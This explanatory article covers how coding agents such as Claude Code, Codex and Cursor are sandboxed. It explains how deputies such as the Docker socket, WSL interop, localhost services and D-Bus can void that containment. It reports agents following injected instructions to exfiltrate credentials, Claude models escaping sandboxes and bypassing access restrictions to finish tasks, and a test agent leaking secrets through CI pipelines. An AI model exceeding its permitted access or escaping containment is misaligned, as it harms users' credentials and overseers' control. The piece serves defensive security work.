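# Permissions that undo an AI agent's sandbox

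## How an AI agent is sandboxed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor work on a developer's own computer, where they edit files, install packages and run tests, largely by running commands. Agent makers offer a sandbox, which limits what a program and the programs it starts can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits. The containment boundary separates what the agent can affect from what the sandbox is meant to deny it. Whoever configures the sandbox can allow exceptions. Some exceptions look minor but give the agent access to nearly everything outside the boundary, because they let it send requests to a program outside the sandbox that acts on its behalf.

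### What happens when an agent runs a command

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model the user's task and a list of tools. When the model's output names the shell tool and gives a command line, the harness runs that command as a new process on the user's machine and returns whatever it prints to the model. The model then chooses the next action. A long task can take many of these rounds.

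When an AI agent runs a command, the new process runs under the user's account. Unless something stops it, the process can open any file the user can open, including saved passwords and keys, and connect to any server the user can reach. It can also start other processes. For example, running a project's tests executes the test code, the project's own code and every library they load, and usually nobody has read all of it. It is therefore hard to tell from the text of a command what it will do.

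One reason not to trust the commands an agent chooses is prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly follows instructions in material it reads, such as a web page or a project's readme file. Hostile text can also arrive through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment work in such a case, because the instruction came from the user and contained nothing unusual for a filter to detect.

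Agents are also sandboxed because they make mistakes. Cursor's *Agent Security* lists hallucinations, along with prompt injection, as a cause of unexpected behavior. Better models make fewer mistakes, but Anthropic says they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, as well as the limits of its own fetch tool. It reports minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

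Training reduces these risks but does not eliminate them. Anthropic reported that, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A sandbox limits the damage a bad command can do, though it does little to make such a command less likely.

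### How the operating system enforces the limits

A process can reach the disk or the network only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A local sandbox enforces its limits there. On macOS, agents use the built-in Seatbelt framework. The harness starts the command under a profile, a set of rules about files, connections and other behavior, and the kernel blocks whatever the profile does not permit. On Linux, the usual tool is bubblewrap, which starts the command inside namespaces. These are private views of the machine's resources, in which a directory can appear read-only or be missing altogether. Processes that the command starts inherit the same limits, so the sandbox also covers anything unexpected that a test suite launches.

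Network access needs finer control than on or off, because a command that installs a package needs to reach only the package server. The common solution is a filtering proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the command. In Claude Code on Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. In both cases, the command sends its traffic to the proxy, which connects only if the requested host name matches a list of allowed domains. Tools that don't use the proxy, including most database drivers, fail even when their host is on the list.

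Anthropic notes that the proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it allows or blocks connections based only on the host name and cannot examine what a command sends to an approved host.

File limits and network limits are also much weaker without each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced the Claude Code sandbox, explains that an agent with free network access could send out the user's private keys, while an agent with free file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access that way.

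In the design that post describes, the command reaches the proxy through a Unix socket, a channel that programs on one machine use to exchange messages. A Unix socket is usually named by a file path. It is one form of inter-process communication (IPC), which is any way for running programs to send each other messages. Many of the messages on such channels go to background services, programs that run without a window and wait for requests. For example, one service may hold the user's login keys, and another may start and stop containers. These services were running before the agent's command began, and the limits on the command do not apply to them.

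Sandboxes therefore have to control sockets as well as files and network hosts. On Linux, they can do this with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters the system calls a process may make. The seccomp filter is optional in Anthropic's Claude Code, and without it the Linux sandbox does not block Unix sockets. Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

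### Containers and virtual machines

A user can also isolate the whole agent, rather than limit single commands, by running it in a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own file system and process list but shares the kernel of its host, the machine it runs on. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on hardware that a program called a hypervisor simulates or divides up. A process that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel from inside a container may gain control of the host, whereas a process that takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* accordingly ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation, but also as the most work to set up.

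Anthropic's products use both containers and virtual machines. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container hardened with gVisor, software that sits between the container and the host's kernel. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on a desktop computer, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared with it, while the user's credentials stay on the host. Anthropic's stated reason is that a developer can usually judge whether a shell command is safe to approve, but an office worker should not have to.

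Strong isolation has drawbacks. At first the entire Cowork agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the local MCP servers, programs that give an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the host. Separately, corporate security teams complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

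### The default boundary in Claude Code

Claude Code is a useful example because its documentation is unusually detailed. As Anthropic described it in October 2026, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It covers shell commands and the processes they start on macOS, Linux and the Linux subsystem of Windows, but not on Windows itself. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default, although a setting makes it exit instead.

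When the sandbox is on, a command can write to the user's working directory, any directories the user has added, and a temporary directory. Some files in those directories stay read-only, including Claude Code's own settings, the shell's startup files, and hooks, which are scripts that the version-control system Git runs automatically. This is meant to stop a command from widening its own access by editing a file that a program outside the sandbox will later load or run.

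Reading is much less restricted. A sandboxed command can read the entire computer except for certain directories, and it can read credential files unless the user lists them for protection. Network access is more tightly controlled. The list of allowed domains starts out empty, and a command that needs a new domain waits for a decision. The user makes that decision in most modes, but in auto mode a classifier (a second model that reviews actions) makes it. This combination is reasonable because compilers and other tools read files from all over the disk, but it leaves the network list as the main obstacle to sending a stolen key to an attacker.

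A good deal of Claude Code runs outside this sandbox:

- The built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. If the user bars sandboxed commands from reading a directory, the file-reading tool can still open it, and the list of allowed domains does not limit the web-fetching tool.
- Local MCP servers run with the user's full access.
- So do command hooks, which are commands that the user has told Claude Code to run automatically at set moments.

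Users who want all of this behind one boundary have to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to an entire program.

### The defaults of Codex and Cursor

Codex and Cursor use much the same mechanisms but have different defaults. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 and kept its agent harness. Cursor's documentation from earlier that month uses the old name. The table compares Claude Code's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's from June 2026, and Cursor's *Run Modes* from November 2026.

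| Default | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sandbox | Off | On | On in the recommended mode, for shell commands that can work inside it |
| Reading | Whole computer, apart from certain directories | Files in general; a profile can deny particular paths | Whole computer, apart from protected files |
| Writing | Working directory, added directories, a per-user temporary directory | Workspace, including temporary directories | Workspace and the machine's temporary directories |
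| Network | No domains at first; each new one needs approval | Off | A built-in list of domains plus the user's own |
| Protected paths in the workspace | Agent settings, shell startup files, Git hooks and configuration | Git directory, agent settings | Git hooks and configuration, editor and agent settings |

Codex has the strictest network limits of the three. Commands have no network access until the user turns it on or approves a request. The user has to enable the filtering proxy separately, and without it, turning the network on allows unrestricted outbound access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* confirms that the sandbox applies automatically in the default mode. Codex also has a native Windows sandbox, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) covers the file and network limits on all three operating systems.

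Cursor's default is the most convenient and probably the loosest. Its built-in list covers package managers and language tools, so ordinary installations work without a prompt. But the list also includes large general-purpose sites such as github.com, which Anthropic gives as an example of an entry broad enough to let data leak out. Cursor's agent can also read files across the whole system by default. In October 2026, Cursor added an optional mode that requires approval for reads outside the workspace.

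### Permission rules and the sandbox

All three products also have permission rules, which people easily confuse with the sandbox. Permission rules apply before an action happens. The harness checks the text of a command and then runs it, blocks it or asks the user, and in some modes a classifier takes the user's place. The sandbox limits what the process can reach while it runs, whatever the command's text.

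Suppose a user has a rule that approves the project's test command. The command's text matches the rule, so the tests start. If a library in the project has been tampered with and tries to read a private key and send it away, the rule has no further effect, but the sandbox is still in force and its network limits can stop the key from leaving. Anthropic writes that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". *Sandboxing*, from the makers of the code editor Zed, similarly describes tool permissions as of limited use once an agent tries to run a complicated script. Cursor describes its run modes, which decide what needs approval, as best-effort guardrails and not a hard security boundary.

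Rules are still necessary because they cover the tools that run outside the sandbox. The sandbox makes it practical to ask the user less often, which matters because people who see many prompts stop reading them. Claude Code has one mode in which sandboxed commands run without a prompt and another that keeps the usual prompts. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a later revision of the same documentation, begins by stating that commands go through the regular permission process unless the user picks the mode without prompts.

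The two controls interact when the sandbox causes a command to fail. In Claude Code and Cursor, the agent can then propose rerunning the command outside the sandbox, and Codex can ask for approval to go beyond its sandbox's limits. Depending on the product and the mode, the user, a rule or a classifier decides, so a mistaken approval can let a command run entirely outside the sandbox. Anthropic contrasts this with the first version of Cowork, where the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and no component outside it could grant an exception.

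Developers need exceptions to the sandbox because some common tools, including Docker, do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and others need access to an additional directory or server. Claude Code accepts additional writable paths, domains and sockets, and it can exempt chosen commands from the sandbox. Cursor reads additional paths and domains from a configuration file, and one of its modes runs everything without a sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three ready-made profiles for Codex: one allows only reading, one allows writing in the workspace, and one removes the local sandbox restrictions. OpenAI also says two network settings "deliberately widen the trust boundary", one of which gives sandboxed commands access to every Unix socket on the machine. Users of these products cannot always tell from a setting's name how much access it adds.

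## Permission and authority

A permission is what a program may do directly, such as open a file or send a request to a service. A program's authority is every effect it can cause, including the effects that other programs produce when they act on its requests. A sandbox is supposed to limit authority, but the name of a setting usually describes a permission.

The distinction in this form comes from *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis about letting programs cooperate when they don't trust each other. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a Unix system's password file. Another program, Bob, doesn't, but may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends into the file, then Bob has authority to write to it. Authority that a program gains through another program's permissions is called transitive privilege. Bob's authority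 depends on Alice's behavior as well as on the permissions. If Alice ignored Bob's messages, Bob would have no authority over the file, even though the permissions would be the same.

Alan Karp, a security researcher, gave a more familiar example in *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), an August thread on a mailing list about capability-based security. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a site's home page. But the server sends the file's contents to anyone who requests the page, so the file is not a safe place to keep secrets, though it would seem safe from the permissions alone. A visitor has authority to see what is in the file without having permission to read it.

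Karp also points out that a program's authority changes when a program it calls starts to behave differently, even if the calling program's permissions stay the same. An update to a background service can therefore let a sandboxed agent do more without any change to the sandbox's configuration.

David Nicol, who started the thread, had defined the terms differently, with permission as the effects a policy allows and authority as the effects an actor can actually cause. Karp replied that permission is only the ability to invoke something, and that the effects of doing so belong to authority. Mark Miller, who wrote the thesis, added that permission never exceeds authority, and that the usual mistake is to give a program more authority than intended.

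The exchange separates intention from permission, which Nicol's definition treats as one. Someone might let an agent contact a service so that its tests can start a database, but the configuration permits the agent to send that service any request. Rob Meijer, another participant, compared this to lending someone a car. The borrower can drive to the hospital, as the owner intended, but can also drive into a canal, because the owner cannot lend only the first ability.

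### Current and eventual bounds

Permissions can change while programs run, so Miller distinguishes current permissions from eventual permissions, which include any that a program will later hold. Eventual authority covers the effects the program will be able to cause, directly or through others. For example, a command that cannot write outside its workspace may be able to do so in the next session if it can edit the settings that session will load. Claude Code therefore keeps its own settings read-only for sandboxed commands.

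In general, nobody can compute the eventual sets exactly, because they depend on how every program involved will behave. Miller instead calculates larger sets that are certain to contain them. The table lists the main ones, and each set contains the one above it.

| Set | What it takes into account | Miller's assessment |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Current permissions | The permissions in force now | Trivial to check, but misses indirect access |
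| Eventual permissions | Also how programs will pass permissions on | Intractable, and still misses indirect access |
| Eventual authority | Also what programs will do for each other | The right target, but intractable |
| Behavior-based bound on authority | The permissions, plus the known behavior of some programs | Safe, and often precise enough to be useful |
| Topology-based bound on authority | Only which programs can reach which | Safe and easy, but rejects many acceptable policies |

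If a resource is missing from either of the last two sets, the program will never have authority over it, but a resource's presence shows only that the program might. Reviewing a sandbox's configuration line by line checks only current permissions, the first row of the table.

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-wrote, gives formal definitions for a small object-oriented programming language. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, restates them. Objects play the parts of Alice, Bob and the file. Let σ be the state of a program P at some moment. The current permissions of an object *o*, written CP(σ, *o*), are *o* itself, the objects its fields refer to and, while one of its methods is running, the objects in that method's variables. The eventual permissions combine these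 sets over every state σ′ that P can reach from σ:

EP(P, σ, *o*) = ⋃ CP(σ′, *o*) ∩ dom(σ)

The last term restricts the result to objects that already exist in σ. An object *o* has current authority over another object if a call to one of *o*'s methods, with arguments that *o* has permission to use, can change that other object. Eventual authority again combines the results over all reachable states.

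These definitions are too narrow for a sandbox. They count only changes, so Karp's web visitor, who alters nothing, would have no authority over the home page. But an agent can do harm just by reading a private key. In *authority question* (Aldrich, 2021), an earlier thread on the same mailing list, Jonathan Aldrich raised another gap. Suppose an object never uses a file itself but passes it to others, who use it later. Under the 2016 definition, that object may have no authority over the file, although Aldrich thought it must have had authority to pass the file on. A service that issues login tokens is in much the same position.

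Koepe also includes an example that seems to contradict Miller's claim that permission never exceeds authority. An object holds a reference to a second object, but the first object's only method does nothing, so it has permission without authority. The disagreement arises because the example treats the object's code as fixed. In the 2021 thread, Miller recommended examining specific code only on the defending side, and treating an attacker as any code that might be admitted to that role. An object that might contain any code could use its reference. It is safest to treat commands in an agent's sandbox the same way and assume they will use any permission they have, because a language model writes them and they run libraries that nobody has read.

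### How one permission can void a boundary

In terms of sandboxes, the case of Alice and Bob becomes a short argument:

1. The sandbox denies the agent a resource.
2. The policy lets the agent send requests to a deputy, a program outside the sandbox that acts on them.
3. The deputy can use the resource.
4. The deputy does not check whether the requester should have it.

So the agent has authority over the resource.

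The third premise needs to be a little stronger than it looks, because the deputy has to be able to use the resource in carrying out a request. A clock service that runs as root, the Linux account with full administrator rights, may be able to overwrite any file on the machine, but if it only ever answers with the time, no request can make it do so. With this stronger premise, the conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to make at least one premise false.

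Products differ in which resources the sandbox denies. A deputy that can only read files adds little in Claude Code, where commands can already read most of the disk. It would matter more in Codex with a profile that denies certain paths. It can also make sense to allow direct access to the small part of a denied resource that the agent needs. If a test suite needs a database, the user can put a disposable one inside the sandbox, where the agent can use it harmlessly without sending requests across the boundary.

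The policy may allow requests that nobody consciously approved. If a sandbox leaves Unix sockets open, the agent may be able to use any service whose socket the user's account can open as a deputy, meaning a program outside the sandbox that acts on the agent's requests. The agent can also make a request by writing a file that an outside program later runs. Blocking the channel is probably the most dependable way to stop the agent from using a deputy to get around the sandbox, because the sandbox enforces the block however well or badly the deputy is written. However, anything that needed the deputy stops working.

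The deputy's own access is often far wider than its job requires. Miller's example is the card game Solitaire, which needs little more than a window, the player's clicks and a file for the score, but on the operating systems common in 2006 it could do everything its user could do. Many background services on a developer's computer still have this kind of ambient authority, which is access that a program has because of whose account it runs under. Running the deputy under a separate account or in its own sandbox reduces what it can do for anyone, but this doesn't help much when the deputy's purpose is to manage the whole machine.

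Many deputies check only which user a request comes from. One example is PolicyKit, which Linux desktop services use to decide whether to perform a privileged action. In the 2012 comments under *CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (Kerrisk, 2012), an article on the Linux news site LWN, one reader described PolicyKit's rules as having the form "this user may set the date". Another objected that any program could then send any message its user was allowed to send. An agent's commands run under the user's account, so they would pass such a check.

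A deputy can do better by examining the request, as the filtering proxy for network access does. The first three premises are true of the proxy, and only its check of host names makes the fourth false. Because it checks only the host name, the proxy normally doesn't restrict what the agent sends to an approved host.

An agent's permissions can undo its sandbox even when every program works as intended. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that runs in a sandboxed container but can start CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems that build, test and deploy software. The pipelines have production passwords and permission to deploy. The agent can write a script and have a pipeline run it, which gives the agent access to things its container was blocking.

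Goel also tested a small agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in four scenarios, running each ten times before adding any mitigation. In one scenario, pipeline scripts sent secrets out, and all ten runs were unsafe. Goel built the scenarios to bring out these risks, and the model is now old, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in real use. It does suggest that an agent may use a powerful deputy as a normal part of a task, without trying to escape.

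### Adding one edge to a graph

A small example shows how quickly authority can grow. Imagine a developer's machine as a graph in which an arrow means "may use or send requests to":

- command → workspace
- command → proxy
- proxy → package server
- proxy → every other server
- task runner → the user's other files and saved keys
- task runner → every server
- task runner → new programs outside the sandbox

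The proxy forwards traffic only to the package server. The task runner is a background service that starts any program a requester names, under the user's account and with no sandbox. At first no arrow runs from the command to the task runner, but then the user adds one, perhaps because a build tool needs it.

| | Before | After |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Permissions | Workspace, proxy | Workspace, proxy, task runner |
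| Authority, using what is known about behavior | Workspace, package server | Workspace, all servers, the user's other files and saved keys, new programs outside the sandbox |
| Authority, from the arrows alone | Workspace, all servers | The same as in the row above |

(The two authority rows leave out the proxy and the task runner themselves.)

The command has gained one permission, and its authority now covers everything in the graph. All the older rules still apply, so the command cannot open the user's keys itself and the proxy refuses connections to unlisted servers. But these rules no longer matter, because they don't apply to programs that the task runner starts. Shortening the proxy's list of allowed servers would not help, for the same reason.

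The two authority rows correspond to Miller's two bounds. Before the change, judging by the arrows alone, the command can reach every server because the proxy can. Someone relying on that bound would reject a reasonable setup. Taking the proxy's behavior into account corrects the mistake. After the change, the two rows agree because the task runner accepts every request, so knowing its behavior doesn't rule anything out. A deputy that behaves this way is unrestricted, so a crude analysis of the graph is accurate in the cases that matter most. Computing authority automatically for a real machine is much harder.

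The graph also helps explain why such a permission looks minor. Miller writes that "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." The new arrow is permission to send messages over one channel in the sandbox's frame of reference, and permission to start programs in the task runner's. A sandbox's settings describe channels, files and hosts, so the user sees only the first description.

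### What counts as a full-access permission

A full-access permission is a single permission whose authority covers most or all of what the containment boundary is meant to deny. The arrow to the task runner is an example. Whether a permission qualifies depends on the boundary and the deputy, so the same line in a configuration file can be harmless on one machine and grant full access on another. "Most or all" leaves some room for judgment. A permission to use a deputy that has all of the user's access but not root access still qualifies if the sandbox was there to protect the user's files and accounts.

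Full-access permissions differ from software bugs because the software is working as intended. The task runner in the example does what its documentation promises, so installing updates won't help, and a scanner for known vulnerabilities will find nothing. If a command instead escapes the sandbox through a flaw in the kernel or in a service, the software's makers can release a fix. Some cases are mixed, since a bug can remove the restrictions on a carefully restricted deputy. Permission to contact that deputy becomes reasonable again once the bug is fixed.

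Some settings are openly broad, such as those in Codex and Cursor that turn the sandbox off. People may choose these unwisely, but they can see roughly what they are choosing. The full-access permissions discussed here give wide access through a deputy, and the text of the setting may not mention that access. OpenAI's option to allow every Unix socket is somewhere in between, because the setting mentions only sockets but its documentation includes a warning.

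An agent can also leak data through a permitted channel. If it is allowed to connect to a large code-hosting site, it can post anything it can already read. This can be very harmful, but it gives the agent no new access to the machine. Miller similarly distinguishes the leakage of access rights, which the thesis is about, from the leakage of information. The distinction is less clear when the information is a password or a private key, because anyone who learns it can use it. A leaked cloud key may be worth more to an attacker than control of the developer's laptop.

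### Linux capabilities as a test

Linux is a demanding test of these ideas because its developers meant to create small, limited permissions. Traditionally, a Unix process had either all of root's power or none of it. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided that power into separate privileges called Linux capabilities, which are largely unrelated to the capabilities in capability-based security. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, the goal is that a compromised program with one or more of these privileges should do less damage than the same program running as root.

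In January 2011 Brad Spengler, the developer of the grsecurity patches, reviewed all 35 Linux capabilities then in existence. According to LWN's *Spengler* (2011), 20 of them could lead to full root privileges. His first version listed 15, and corrections from commenters raised the count to 18 within days. Even 15 would mean that more than two in five of these supposedly limited privileges were roughly as powerful as root. One commenter called the review an attempt to scare people into using grsecurity, while others were grateful for the tedious work. Linux now has 41 capabilities, so the 2011 proportion should not be applied to the current list.

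These cases fit the four premises fairly well if the kernel is the deputy. The system denies a process root's full power but lets it request one group of privileged operations. The kernel can do anything on the machine. It checks that the process holds the right Linux capability, but not whether the operation will give the process the rest of root's power.

Michael Kerrisk's article describes how one of them, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, became so broad. A kernel developer who adds a privileged feature has to choose which Linux capability should control it. Developers had little guidance and nobody was in charge of the choice, so many picked CAP_SYS_ADMIN because its name suggested system administration. In Linux 3.2, Kerrisk counted 451 uses of it among 1,167 uses of all capabilities. Excluding device drivers and code for processors other than x86, its share had risen from 16% in Linux 2.2 to 30% in Linux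 3.2. In a 2019 comment on LWN's *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, Kerrisk put its share of all uses in Linux 5.2 at just over 45%, up from 38% in Linux 3.2.

CAP_SYS_ADMIN illustrates Karp's point about changing behavior on a large scale. A process granted it one year could do more a few years later, even though the administrator had edited nothing. The manual now tells kernel developers to avoid it if they possibly can, and says it can plausibly be called "the new root". Developers have created narrower alternatives for a few of its functions, such as performance monitoring, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN still allows those functions.

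Splitting CAP_SYS_ADMIN further might not help. One reader of Kerrisk's article argued that forty privileges equivalent to root are no better than one. Another, who ran containers, preferred new features to go under CAP_SYS_ADMIN because everyone already knew it was dangerous. Otherwise, each new kernel might quietly add power to a privilege the containers already had. This argument has some merit, since a permission that people know is broad is safer than several that only look narrow.

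#### Does the holder have to run arbitrary code?

The main reply to Spengler, from several LWN readers, was that a Linux capability is equivalent to root only if an attacker can run arbitrary code in the program that holds it. Many bugs give an attacker much less. Suppose an attacker can trick a background service into writing to the wrong file, and the service's only capability is unrelated to files. If the service ran as root, the bug might be enough to take over the machine. With only that capability, the attacker would need a second bug. One reader concluded that even the 20 capabilities were slightly better than root, because they made some bugs less serious.

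Spengler's supporters answered that it is fair to assume a program has been taken over, because the whole purpose of Linux capabilities is to limit the damage after that happens. Spengler added that once one person publishes reusable attack code, unskilled attackers can use it too. Other readers objected that some of the routes depended on how a system was set up, or took days where root would have been immediate, and that such differences matter in practice. Both sides have a point, because the critics were asking whether capabilities prevent some attacks, while Spengler was asking whether they contain an attacker who has already succeeded.

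The reply relies on the program's code as a barrier, so it is much weaker for an agent that runs arbitrary commands. A service does a fixed set of things, and an attacker must find a bug to make it do anything else. A coding agent's shell tool runs whatever command the model writes, so the condition in the reply is met from the start, without a bug. If the agent's own commands hold one of the root-equivalent privileges, they should be treated as having root.

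Limiting privileges still gives some protection against accidents. One of Kerrisk's readers used Linux capabilities mainly to stop programs from accidentally using powers they were never supposed to use, and agents make mistakes too. A mistyped command is unlikely to turn one limited privilege into full control. But this is less reassuring for a capable agent that is determined to finish a task, since Anthropic has already seen its models find ways around restrictions.

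Hallyn (2012), who maintains the capabilities code in Linux, mentioned another protection in a comment on Kerrisk's article. When a program starts another program, its Linux capabilities do not carry over, so an attacker who uses it to open a shell does not automatically get a privileged one. This would be valuable for agents, which work by starting other programs. But Linux 4.3 later added "ambient" capabilities, which do carry over to ordinary programs, so whether an agent has this protection depends on how its environment grants the privilege.

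The system around the agent can also limit what it gains from root. Root in a disposable virtual machine that holds no passwords gives an agent much less than root on a developer's laptop. Containers provide less protection than virtual machines, and they may start with privileges that nobody requested. *KubeCap* (2026), a study of Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, explains that Kubernetes has no fixed default set of Linux capabilities. The underlying software supplies one, and a container keeps it unless its configuration drops the privileges it doesn't need. According to the study, the risk comes from privileges that a workload keeps but doesn't need. An agent that only edits code and runs tests may well need none of these capabilities.

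The reply to Spengler applies fully if a separate program holds the privilege. Suppose an agent needs to set the clock for a test. If its commands have the Linux capability for this, any code they run can do everything the capability allows. Alternatively, a small helper outside the sandbox can hold the capability and accept only a time within a certain range. The agent can still run any code it likes inside the sandbox, but it would have to find a bug in the helper to make it do anything else.

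## Sockets and local services

Most background services on a developer's computer do much more than a helper that can only set the clock. Programs reach these services through a Unix socket, a network port or a shared message bus.

### The Docker socket

Docker builds and runs containers. The command that a developer types sends requests through a Unix socket to the Docker daemon, a background service that builds images (the file systems from which containers start) and starts and stops the containers. A coding agent may need Docker because many projects test their software in containers or need a database that runs in one.

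The Docker daemon runs as root unless the user sets it up otherwise. According to Docker's security documentation, the daemon will on request share a host directory, or even the host's entire file system, with a container, without limiting what the container can do there. Docker therefore advises that "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon". It also advises extra care in checking user input on web servers that create containers, since a malicious user could otherwise make the daemon create any container.

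All four premises of the argument about deputies hold here. The sandbox blocks the agent from most of the host, the open socket lets the agent send requests to the daemon, the daemon can use the whole machine to carry them out, and the daemon doesn't check whether the requester should have that access. The socket's file permissions limit which accounts can connect, but the agent's commands run under the developer's account, which normally has access to the socket if the developer uses Docker. The daemon is much like the task runner in the earlier example, except that it has root privileges instead of only the user's.

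Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that allowing the Docker socket "effectively grants access to the host system". Docker's *Advanced configurations*, written for an early version of Docker's agent sandboxes, says that an agent with the socket can start or stop any container on the host, access stored data and potentially escape the sandbox. Docker recommended the option only to users who fully trusted the code the agent was working with. Few users can meet that condition, because a common reason for having a sandbox is that nobody has read all of the code.

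Docker also has a rootless mode, in which the daemon runs without root privileges. This weakens the third premise, since the daemon can do only what its own account allows. But if that account is the developer's, the agent still gains access to the developer's files and saved keys, which are often what the sandbox was meant to protect.

Sometimes the user never chose to open the socket. According to AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), ai-jail, a sandbox for coding agents, made the Docker socket available inside the sandbox whenever the host had one, until July 2026. It did so without warning, although the project's readme described the choice as favoring usability. A user then reported it as a sandbox escape that amounted to root on the host. The maker agreed and released a new version the same day that requires users to ask for Docker access.

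Makers of AI agents classify this kind of exposure differently. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a similar Docker exposure in Cursor as a high-severity flaw that version 3.0.0 fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI document access to the Docker socket as a setting to use with care.

A user who needs Docker can instead let certain Docker commands run outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests this for Claude Code, and OpenAI says rules for specific commands are often a better fit than broadly expanding access. Any process in the sandbox can use an open socket, including a process running a library that someone has tampered with. But an exemption in Claude Code applies only to command lines that match a pattern, and those commands still go through the permission rules.

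A command exempted from the sandbox runs with the user's full access, and a pattern that matches every Docker command allows everything Docker can do. Even a narrow pattern may allow more than it seems to. Anthropic gives the example of Docker Compose, which starts groups of containers according to a file. That file is often in the project, where the agent can edit it, so someone still has to check it before approving the command.

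### The Windows host behind WSL2

WSL2 runs Linux in a virtual machine on a Windows computer. It also lets people start Windows programs from the Linux command line, for example to open a file in a Windows editor. According to Anthropic, WSL passes each such request to Windows over a Unix socket.

The deputy in this case is the part of WSL that starts the Windows program. Claude Code's sandbox relies on the Linux kernel to enforce its limits, and a Windows program does not run on that kernel. A command that can start one can therefore reach whatever the developer's Windows account can. WSL's virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because WSL deliberately allows commands inside it to start Windows programs outside it.

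The second premise, that the policy allows requests, is the easiest for a user to make false. But Claude Code can block the socket used to start Windows programs only if the optional seccomp filter is present. Without the filter, the agent has permission to use the socket even though nobody granted it. A user who has the filter but wants to start Windows programs must turn on a setting that opens every Unix socket to sandboxed commands, which also gives the agent access to every other service that listens on one in that Linux installation.

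### Services on localhost

Localhost is the network address a computer uses for itself. Developers' test servers, databases and debugging tools often listen there, so an agent working on a website may need to connect to localhost to check whether the site loads.

By default, Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from connecting directly to services outside the sandbox. On Linux, each command has its own localhost, where it can start and test a server, but it cannot directly reach the host's services. If a command needs one of those services, the user has to run that command outside the sandbox. On macOS, the user can turn on the allowLocalBinding setting instead.

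"Binding" means claiming a port to listen on, but Anthropic's setting for it lets commands connect to every port on localhost as well as run their own servers. Anthropic warns that a service which requires no authentication, such as a debugger, can then act for the command outside the sandbox. OpenAI's Codex has a setting with almost the same name, but it turns off a guard that blocks local and private addresses. Users can't tell from either name which services the agent will be able to reach.

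How much authority the agent gains depends on which service is listening. Access to a disposable database of invented test data gives it little, so the third premise fails. A debugger can typically inspect and change a running program, and if it accepts any connection, all four premises hold. If a service requires a password that the agent doesn't have, the fourth premise is false. But passwords for development databases are often in the project's configuration files, where the agent may be able to read them.

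Users can often allow a single service rather than all of them. In Claude Code's list of permitted destinations, an IP address covers every service at that address unless the user adds a port, which limits the entry to whatever listens on that port. Codex also lets users list a particular local address.

A harmless-looking host name can also lead to a local service, because whoever controls the name decides which address it points to. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has looked up each permitted name and refused to connect if the name leads only to local addresses, including the one a cloud server uses to get information about itself. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the name gave. The proxy still connects to an IP address that the user has explicitly allowed.

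The makers of a service can also reduce the risk. Docker's daemon originally listened on localhost, where a web page could trick the user's browser into sending requests to the daemon. In version 0.5.2 Docker replaced this with a Unix socket, partly to let file permissions limit who could connect. The change helped against web pages and other accounts, but it doesn't stop a program running under the developer's own account.

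Cursor fixed a similar problem in its cloud agents in March 2026. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613* describes a local service that accepted connections without authentication, so hostile web content in the agent's browser could reach it and run code in the agent's session. Cursor fixed this by requiring authentication, which makes the fourth premise false. The damage stayed within the affected cloud sandbox or session, though the session could contain credentials and access tokens.

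### The desktop message bus

On most Linux desktops, programs exchange messages through a system called D-Bus. A program connects to the bus through one socket and then addresses other programs by name. One connection can therefore give an agent access to many programs that can act on its behalf, and their number changes as the user installs software.

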